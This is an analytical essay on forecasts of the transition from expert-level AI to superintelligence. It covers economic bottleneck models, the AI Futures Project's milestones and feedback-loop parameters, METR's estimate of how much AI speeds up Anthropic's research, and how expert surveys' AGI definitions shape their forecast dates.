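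The historical data behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past, a method they describe as a "heroic measurement". Forecasts of future growth are even more disputed. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, a little higher than in their March draft. Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30 per cent because he or she expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives weak links as the main reason that the two groups' forecasts differ so much.

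In the model, improving machines at tasks they already do well adds almost nothing to output, but having them take over the last few tasks adds a great deal. With a σ of 0.3, infinite productivity at 95 per cent of the economy raises output only 3.6-fold. By this reasoning, a system as good as people at everything could matter more than one that was vastly superhuman at most things and useless at the rest.

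### Computing power in AI research

AI research should be one of the easiest fields to speed up because it needs few laboratories and no patients, but researchers still need computing power to test their ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing power used for experiments from that used to run the AI researchers and to train the final model. A shortage of any of these could slow progress, as could a shortage of data or of people to do the tasks that AI can't.

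Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether thinking can replace experiments. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how research computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to cheaper computing by using much more of it per employee, computing and employees are probably substitutes.

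Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that computing and researchers can easily substitute for each other. Their second was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two estimates use the same data but count different inputs. The first counts computing power, which became much cheaper. The second counts experiments close to the size of the leading models, and these became more expensive because the models grew faster than the price of computing fell. A company with ten times as much computing power can't run any more of these experiments if each one needs ten times as much.

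With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in researchers would multiply effective research effort by about 35 under the first estimate and leave it unchanged under the second. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. The first estimate has better data behind it, but taking the size of the leading models into account changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that estimate were correct.

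Even the first estimate is fragile. It fell to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements rather than substitutes, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training every year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong.

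The data can't settle whether computing power will hold back a large workforce of AI researchers. According to Whitfill and Wu, the answer probably depends on how well researchers can use small experiments to predict how a method will work at full scale. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gives reliable predictions, the same computers can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A fixed ability to make these predictions doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's long-run results. But if AI researchers became better at it than people, and not just faster, they would need less and less computing for each discovery.

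### Waiting for people

Expert-level AI systems are sometimes limited by how much time other people have to act on their output. AI systems now find software flaws faster than programmers can deal with them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent of the total therefore had a recorded fix, though many of the reports may have been too recent for anyone to have acted on them.

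Someone still has to confirm that each reported flaw is real and that the patch won't break anything else, and then users have to install it. Writing the patches is unlikely to be the main difficulty, since AI can draft those too. If the maintainers can review ten reports a day, a system that sends them 1,000 a day lengthens the queue without getting more flaws fixed.

A company that controls its own software can speed up more of these steps. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Attackers face even fewer delays, because they need only one unfixed flaw and nobody's approval. Jones warns that weak links may therefore delay the benefits of AI while bringing forward some of its risks.

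The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect delays of this kind almost everywhere. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use the products. They think even very fast progress in methods would not speed up the other two much, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

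Their main historical example is the electric factory. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little for productivity. Factory owners who simply replaced their steam engines gained little. The benefits came after owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers, which took a lot of trial and error.

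The need for safety also slows the development and deployment of AI systems. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let them crash in order to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a sepsis detection tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which comes too late to be much use as a warning.

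The comparison with electricity is imperfect because electric motors couldn't redesign a factory, whereas an expert-level system could help reorganise the business adopting it. A factory owner in 1900 couldn't hire 1,000 engineers who already understood electric production. However, those engineers would still have needed permission to rebuild the factory, and they would have needed to learn many things about it that nobody had written down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a system can't remove them by improving itself.

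Slow adoption is also a much weaker limit in some industries than in others. AI companies have adopted their own systems quickly, and AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. Even if hospitals took decades to adopt expert-level systems, that would do little to delay the research that leads to better ones.

Some of the disagreement is about timing. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who come from both sides of the debate, agree that AI will behave mostly like a normal technology unless and until strong AGI arrives. They expect AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, even after it reaches top scores on existing benchmarks. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth than their opponents about how much the labour market will have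 changed by 2035.

### Tasks with little room above human level

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks at which machines can outperform people by as much as they do in chess. At many other tasks, they argue, people are already close to the best possible performance because the remaining error comes from chance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

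Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, someone who forecasts 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21, and a less skilled forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect 0.22. No amount of intelligence could bring the expected score below 0.21, so the better forecaster's advantage is only 0.01.

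But the probability of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose someone who had read every local newspaper could split these 70 per cent events into two equal groups, with probabilities of 95 and 45 per cent. The best possible score would then fall to about 0.15. A fast system with many copies could read far more than any team of people, and a deeper one might work out what the reports implied. So even if people forecast almost as well as possible with the information they use, much better scores could be possible with all the information that exists.

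Some systems have a firmer limit. Amodei mentions the three-body problem, in which three objects such as stars attract one another and tiny differences in their starting positions soon lead to completely different paths. If the error in a prediction doubles every day, measuring the starting positions 1,000 times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only ten days. Elections probably fall between the three-body problem and chess.

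Critics reject the claim that people are near the limit. "AI is not normal technology" argues that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog summarises the group's reply as a historical argument that each generation's geniuses seem to mark the limit of human ability until someone surpasses them. This is a fair warning against treating today's best performance as a ceiling, but it doesn't answer the point about chance, because even a genius can't reliably predict the toss of a fair coin.

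Persuasion is harder to judge because the prediction covers only getting people to act against their own interests. A chatbot that changed people's political opinions more effectively than professional campaigners would be superhuman at an important kind of persuasion, but it wouldn't refute that prediction.

### What greater depth would add

Amodei proposes thinking about all of these limits in terms of "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little extra intelligence would help solve a given problem. That depends on what the problem lacks. The table applies this idea to speed and copies as well as depth. It includes the five limits that Amodei lists and adds two cases in which thinking itself is scarce.

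| What is lacking | Example | Effect of more speed or copies | Effect of greater depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine expert work | Translating a large program | Large | Small |
| A new idea | Turning CRISPR into a gene-editing tool | Large if experts could have the idea, otherwise none | Large |
| Time in the physical world | Animal experiments and drug trials | More projects at once, but none much shorter | Fewer rounds of experiments |
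| Data | Choosing between theories in particle physics | Small until someone builds a bigger accelerator | Perhaps better ways to collect data |
| Predictability | The three-body problem | Very small | Very small |
| Permission and trust | Clinical trials, nuclear power | Small | Some, if better evidence wins people over |
| A way around physical law | Travelling faster than light | None | None |

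The difference between speed and depth is clearest when experiments are slow. Suppose biologists have 1,000 possible explanations for a disease and each experiment takes a month. If each experiment rules out a tenth of the remaining explanations, they need 66 rounds, or five and a half years, to find the right one. If they choose experiments that rule out half, they need ten rounds, or ten months. Thinking 100 times faster wouldn't save much time in the first case, because the biologists spend nearly all of it waiting for results.

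Even a scientist with perfect judgement, running one experiment at a time, would need about ten rounds to find the right explanation among 1,000, because an experiment with two possible results can't be relied on to rule out more than half of them. When experiments are cheap, money can replace judgement. With 1,000 laboratories, the biologists could test every explanation in the same month. This is easy to imagine with cells in dishes but almost impossible with human patients.

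There is already some evidence that AI can reduce the number of experiments needed in this way. In the "TasteVal" study, Claude Opus 5.5 made better use of computing time than the best human attempts. It might have had better judgement, or just thought for longer about each experiment than a person would. If it was the extra thinking, speed can partly make up for a lack of depth. An expert-level system running at 100 times human speed could spend the equivalent of three months choosing each day's experiment, and few scientists ever plan that carefully. It is unclear how much this would improve its choices.

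Amodei expects most of the limits to hold intelligence back at first and then matter less as AI finds ways around them, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals. But he thinks returns to intelligence diminish. In a footnote quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, he writes that AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine.

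One commenter there sees no reason to be confident of this, since AI could put many times more intellectual work into each bottleneck than civilisation has ever put into any subject. Another suggests that human-like robots could make physical experiments at least ten times faster. In the 100-day project, this would cut the waiting from 20 days to two and make the whole project about 36 times as fast, instead of 4.8 times. But the robots could only speed up work people now do by hand, and cells would still take as long to grow.

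## How forecasting models get from expert level to superintelligence

The transition time between the first expert-level system and the first ASI depends largely on how much AI can help to create more powerful AI. The transition could take months with a great deal of help, or many years with only a little. The AI Futures Project has tried to quantify this.

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then improve themselves. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says the systems become superintelligent about a year after they automate coding. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the forecasts behind the scenario with a more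 careful model and changed several of the milestones.

### Six milestones and what each requires

The main milestone in the 2025 scenario's forecasts was the superhuman coder. It is as productive as the programmers at a company trying to build AGI would be if they were all as good as the best one, each worked 30 times as fast, and there were 30 copies of each. It doesn't have to write better programs than the company's best programmer could, so it can be superhuman through speed and number alone, like the fast copies of the bridge engineer.

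In December 2025 the project switched to an easier milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). An AC does as much coding on its own as the company's human programmers would do without AI, using at most 5 per cent of the company's computing power. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also describes the milestone as the point where the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An AC could be a slightly worse programmer than the best humans and make up for it by writing more code.

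The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all of a company's AI research without people. Despite its name, a SAR only has to match the best human. It must qualify as an AC and have research taste as good as if every researcher at the company were as skilled as the top one. The project's earlier definition fit the name better because it also required the SAR to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. Only the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must have better taste than the best person, by twice the gap between the top researcher and the median one.

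Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) extends the comparison from AI research to virtually all cognitive tasks. In December 2025 it meant AI "at least as good as top human experts" at these tasks, and the April 2026 update kept that wording. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) describes it as "better than" top human experts. A system that exactly equalled the best expert in every field would qualify only under the older wording. The change may be unintentional, since the authors wrote the November post in a hurry and also describe TED-AI in it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

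The 2025 model has a more concrete test for TED-AI. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the system must be able to automate 95 per cent of the remote jobs in the United States. It must also be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once with half the country's AI computing power. A very capable system would therefore fail the test if it needed too much computing power to run enough copies.

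| Milestone | Compared with | Match or excess | Speed or number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The company's best programmer | Match | 30 times the speed, 30 copies of each programmer |
| AC | The company's whole programming staff, without AI | Match in output | Can make up for lower skill |
| SAR | The company's best researcher | Match in research taste | None required since December 2025 |
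| SIAR | The company's best researcher | Excess | None required |
| TED-AI | Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Match in 2025, excess in the November 2026 wording | Enough copies for a tenth of remote jobs |
| ASI | The best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Excess | None required |

### How far above the best human an ASI must be

Bostrom defined superintelligence as intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance, but he didn't specify by how much. The AI Futures Project requires the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

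Chess ratings illustrate how demanding this is. If Carlsen's record of 2882 is the best human performance and the median professional is a grandmaster rated 2500, the gap between them is 382 points, so an ASI would need a rating of 2882 + 2 × 382 = 3646. Its expected score against Carlsen at his peak would be 98.8 per cent. The best program of July 2020, rated 3558, would fall short by 88 points.

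But the project's baseline is the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, if all of them had trained professionally for the task, rather than the median of people who actually work as professionals. Few would become grandmasters. If their median rating were 2000, the gap would be 882 points and an ASI would need a rating of 4646, more than 1,000 points above the 2020 program. Carlsen could expect to score one point in about 26,000 games against such a system. That rating may be unreachable, since a very good opponent can sometimes draw against even a perfect player. Chess could be an exception allowed by "virtually all", but it is odd for a definition of superintelligence to exclude the clearest case of superhuman skill.

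Most fields have no ratings, so the project measures distance in standard deviations. It takes the percentage of people in the relevant population that an AI outperforms and converts it to a distance above the median on a bell curve. A researcher who is better than 999 out of 1,000 people is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. If this is the company's top researcher, a SIAR must be 3.1 + 2 × 3.1 = 9.3 standard deviations above the median.

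Only about one person in 100 billion billion would be 9.3 standard deviations above the median, so the project's definition assumes one could keep sampling people from parallel Earths. This makes the definition coherent, but nobody knows what the best of 100 billion billion researchers could do.

An alternative is to measure what people produce, but then "twice the gap" depends on whether gaps are added or multiplied. The model assumes that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. If gaps are added, the gap is 2.7 times the median researcher's value, and a SIAR would be at 3.7 + 2 × 2.7 = 9.1 times the median. If each standard deviation instead multiplies value by the same factor, a SIAR would be at 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51 times the median. The model uses multiplication, with a slowdown near the limits of intelligence. A survey with 12 responses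 suggests that this is roughly right within the human range, but it is very weak evidence about what happens far above that range.

So the distance has a fairly clear meaning in chess, and some meaning in AI research if one accepts the choice of scale. It is hard to see what "twice as far above the best" adds to "much better than the best" for a judge or a historian. But a forecasting model requires a number, and the date it gives for ASI depends on the number chosen.

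### From coding to research taste

The model describes AI capability with a quantity called effective compute:

E = C × S

C is the computing power used for training, and S is software efficiency. If better algorithms let a developer get the same result with a tenth of the operations, S has risen tenfold. A company can therefore increase effective compute by buying more chips or by finding better methods.

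The first stage in the model is the automation of coding. The original version extended METR's trend in time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete. This required a guess at the time horizon an automated coder (AC) would need. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, cut this guess from three years to one, at an 80 per cent success rate.

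In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in August that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an AC, and added a method they preferred. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that it would be 20 when an AC arrived, and that (uplift − 1) would double every five months. On these estimates, (uplift − 1) has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028. Other considerations brought Kokotajlo's overall median forward to November 2027. Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

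Faster coding lets a company set up more experiments, but running them takes computing power. The model combines the two inputs with a production function of the kind economists use for planes and pilots. Its median elasticity of substitution is about 0.87, which makes coders and computing slight complements. The model also assumes that duplicated work reduces the value of extra coders, so it raises the number of coders to a power, λ, of about 0.5. With equal weights on the two inputs, 100 times as many coders and no extra computing would get through experiments only about 2.9 times as fast.

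Research taste matters so much in the model because a company that can't run many more experiments can still choose better ones. The model's rate of useful research is taste multiplied by the number of experiments, so doubling either has the same effect.

A SAR is only as good as the best human researcher, but using copies of it in place of every researcher makes a large difference. Under the model's assumptions, researchers' average taste is about 1.09 times the median and the top researcher's is 3.7 times, so replacing everyone with copies of the top researcher would make each experiment about 3.4 times as valuable. This probably overstates the gain, because the best people at a company often set the direction for everyone else, so their taste already counts for more than a simple average implies.

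### When each doubling comes faster than the last

Once AI does all the research, better AI makes research faster, which makes AI better again. But discoveries also get harder to find. In the model, the growth rate of software efficiency is:

growth rate of S = T × X / S^β

Here T is research taste, X is the rate of experiments, and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. Each doubling of effective compute, E, multiplies T by 2^m.

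Suppose the company gets no more computing power and runs experiments at a constant rate, so that only taste improves. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies taste by 2^m and difficulty by 2^β. If m is larger than β, taste grows faster than difficulty and progress keeps accelerating. The project calls this a taste-only singularity.

In the median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. A doubling of software efficiency improves taste by about 19 per cent, but makes the next improvement about 24 per cent harder, so progress slows by between 4 and 5 per cent. Taste needs about four such doublings to double once. By then the slowdown has built up, and each doubling of taste takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. The general formula for the ratio of one doubling time to the previous one is:

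b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Small differences in b add up quickly. If the first doubling of taste takes a year and b is 1.2, ten doublings take 26 years. If b is 0.7, roughly the value in the forecasts behind "AI 2027", ten doublings take a little over three years, and in theory infinitely many would take only slightly longer. (In practice physical limits would stop the process well before that.)

The values of m and β aren't known precisely, so the model was run many times with different values. In December 2025, 38 per cent of the simulations met the condition for doublings to speed up, and 17 per cent were at least as aggressive as the earlier forecasts.

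The transition can still be fast if the condition isn't met, because companies keep buying computers and still gain something from faster coding. With Lifland's settings, 43 per cent of simulations got from AC to ASI within three years. Lifland raised the figure to 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Researchers with vast amounts of AI labour might also turn to questions that need fewer experiments. For a transition of less than a year, Lifland raised the figure only from 26 to 30 per cent.

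These figures measure the time from AC to ASI, which is longer than the time from expert level to ASI. An AC can replace programmers while having worse research taste than most researchers. A SAR, or a TED-AI that only matches top experts, is already closer to ASI. The project reported some simulations in which going from SAR to ASI took months, and others in which self-improvement stalled and ASI was delayed until more computers were available.

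Kokotajlo called the model the best one available but trusted its estimate of when this transition begins more than its estimate of how fast it happens. One worry was that the model treats computing power as the main limit on experiments, when some experiments simply take a long time to run. The August update partly addressed this by including the delay between when a company finds a better algorithm and when it has trained an AI model with it, which made very fast transitions less likely.

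### Davidson and Houlden's alternative

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden study the same feedback loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* but start from efficiency instead of taste. Their main evidence is how quickly developers have reduced the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

If AI does the research and its software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is more than 1, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles efficiency again, so progress accelerates without new chips. If r is less than 1, progress slows down.

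The formula for b works here too, with 1/r in place of β/m. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the last, while if r is 0.8, each takes 19 per cent longer. The AI Futures Project's median settings are equivalent to an r of about 0.79, and its earlier forecasts used r values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different stages.

Davidson and Houlden's feedback loop relies mainly on adding more AI workers, whereas the AI Futures Project's relies mainly on making each one more capable. Davidson and Houlden do raise their estimates because better software also makes AI more capable, but they convert that gain into an equivalent number of extra workers. The AI Futures Project objects that this is an unnatural unit. The objection has some force, since nobody knows how many average researchers would equal one with excellent judgement. However, people can measure efficiency, whereas a unit of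 research taste is no easier to observe than a worker-equivalent.

The AI Futures Project also points out that its model includes growth in computing power, which matters for any transition lasting more than a few months. The size of a software explosion depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. To estimate this, Davidson interviewed people about possible gains beyond the efficiency of the human brain and asked others to review the results. In a reply to comments, Davidson called these limits "especially speculative" and accepted that the range should have been much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions.

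### METR's estimate and the forecasts of November 2026

In both models, AI should speed up AI research noticeably before taking it over completely. METR assessed Anthropic to see whether this had begun. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

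The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR puts the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though a ratio near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

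Including other developers' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration is an illusion, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work.

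Faster progress could also have come from more computing power or more staff. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted the evidence for this too, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

Lifland and colleagues used these figures to derive a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, 80 per cent of that is 0.72, and adding 1 gives 1.72. The same calculation would give 1.24 if the true ratio were 1.3, and 2.6 if it were 3.

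AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put it five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the authors had judged that real progress was 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three sets, had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If software and training compute have each contributed half the growth in effective compute, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

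Better software also depends on experiments. If labour and experiment computing matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling its speed takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas are also running out faster than before, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to a tenfold increase. This means each researcher working ten times as fast, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring.

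Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. That fits the tenfold estimate by Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment. However, people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the calculation assumes a particular trade-off between labour and computing. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and thinks that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration points to superintelligence within a year.

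Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
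| Davidson's simplified model, if a software explosion occurs | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors concluded that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at only 50 per cent. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

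The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several rely on data from Anthropic, and some on the same reports by its employees. If those employees overstate how much AI helps them, more than one forecast is too early. But most of the methods leave out the further acceleration that each improvement in AI should bring, which would make their forecasts too late.

The last row of the table needs particular care because Lifland and colleagues kept only simulations that matched METR's figure, which their model had considered unlikely. These simulations are unusual, often with AI research taste already at the level of a median researcher. They may describe the world correctly, but the mismatch may also mean that the model's structure is wrong, which selecting the matching runs won't fix. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, moved the forecast later. Lifland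 and colleagues looked for the source of their earlier error and reached no strong conclusion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised by METR's result, partly because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) He notes that scores for publicly released models alone could reflect a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on internal models. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

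### What the forecasters measured and what they guessed

Building a simpler model is one way to find out which assumptions matter. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa cut the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. One parameter he dropped controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it alone can move the forecast for the AC from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa doubts that anyone can define time horizons well enough to estimate it.

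Kwa's model leaves out research taste and assumes that AI never automates research completely. People do the remaining tasks, so by Amdahl's law automating 99 per cent of tasks multiplies the output of human labour by 100. Even with these cautious assumptions, the median date for 99 per cent automation is 2032. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This gives some confidence in the rough date of automation, but because the model omits research taste, it can't be used to estimate how long superintelligence would take after that.

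The measurements used as inputs also have problems. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, but only a third to half as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies as on METR's. Kokotajlo notes that more skilled people tended to set the human times for METR's longer tasks. The statistical method can also shorten a model's measured horizon when the model improves at some of the tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

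The AI Futures Project says openly that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

| Input | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on coding tasks | METR's tests | Measured, but sensitive to the choice of tasks |
| Current coding uplift | A METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2; an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4 | Measured, with conflicting results |
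| Horizon or uplift needed for an AC | The authors' judgement | Guessed |
| Speed-up from unlimited coding labour | The authors' judgement, with a 90 per cent range from 2 to 201 | Guessed |
| Top researcher's advantage over the median one | Judgement and a very small survey | Mostly guessed |
| Rate at which AI's research taste improves | How fast AI crossed the human range on other measures, much as in AI Impacts' studies | Inferred from other skills |
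| Distance from SAR to TED-AI | A rough conversion from AI research to all cognitive work | Guessed |

METR's study probably understated the uplift from AI, while Anthropic's staff probably overstated it. METR's estimate was likely too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Better surveys could narrow the gap between the two estimates within a year or so. Studies such as "TasteVal" could also reduce the uncertainty about research taste, which had hardly any direct measurements when the project built its model.

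The distance from SAR to TED-AI is harder to estimate. The model measures it as the number of jumps, each as large as the gap between a median researcher and a top one, that a SAR must make before it can match top experts in every other field. A SAR might learn tax law in an afternoon from existing material, or it might need years of records that law firms have never shared and that research taste can't supply.

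## How the choice of threshold changes the forecast date

The AI Futures Project calculates its dates from a model, but most published forecasts of AGI come from asking people to name a year. Recent medians range from 2027 to 2116. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving, and some comes from questions that use similar names for very different thresholds.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

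The widest gap between forecast dates is within a single survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts made in October 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

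Another question was about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 10 per cent date was 2037 and the 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Both also excluded jobs such as jury service, in which being human is itself an advantage.

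The two dates are hard to reconcile because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including coordinating the other tasks, they can do every occupation. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2047 should give full automation at least the same chance by then.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which seems too small a difference to add 69 years. The second difference is a more plausible cause. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest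 job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about intelligent machines in general.

The gap also appeared in both earlier waves of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 wave, which had 352 respondents.

| Survey year | 50 per cent date for all tasks | 50 per cent date for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
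| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The much-quoted dates of 2047 and 2116 come from the 2023 survey, which appears to be the latest wave, and are now more than three years old. People still choose between them to suit their case. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, each side cited a different question from that survey.

Even a fixed threshold gave no fixed date. Half the respondents received probabilities and supplied years, while the other half received years and supplied probabilities. People in the first group expected HLMI in 17 years and people in the second in 34, which is the difference between 2040 and 2057. To get a single date, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

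### Better than nine professionals in ten

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a newer and more regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 wave, which included a question about AGI.

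LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The required level of performance matches the Expert row in the grid by Morris and colleagues, but a system that fell short in even one occupation would not qualify.

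A footnote to the same post describes the threshold differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would make it a superhuman threshold. The post doesn't confirm which wording the panellists saw, but they probably saw the 90th-percentile one, because the post gives it with the question and the results, while the footnote is attached to a passing mention of AGI in the introduction.

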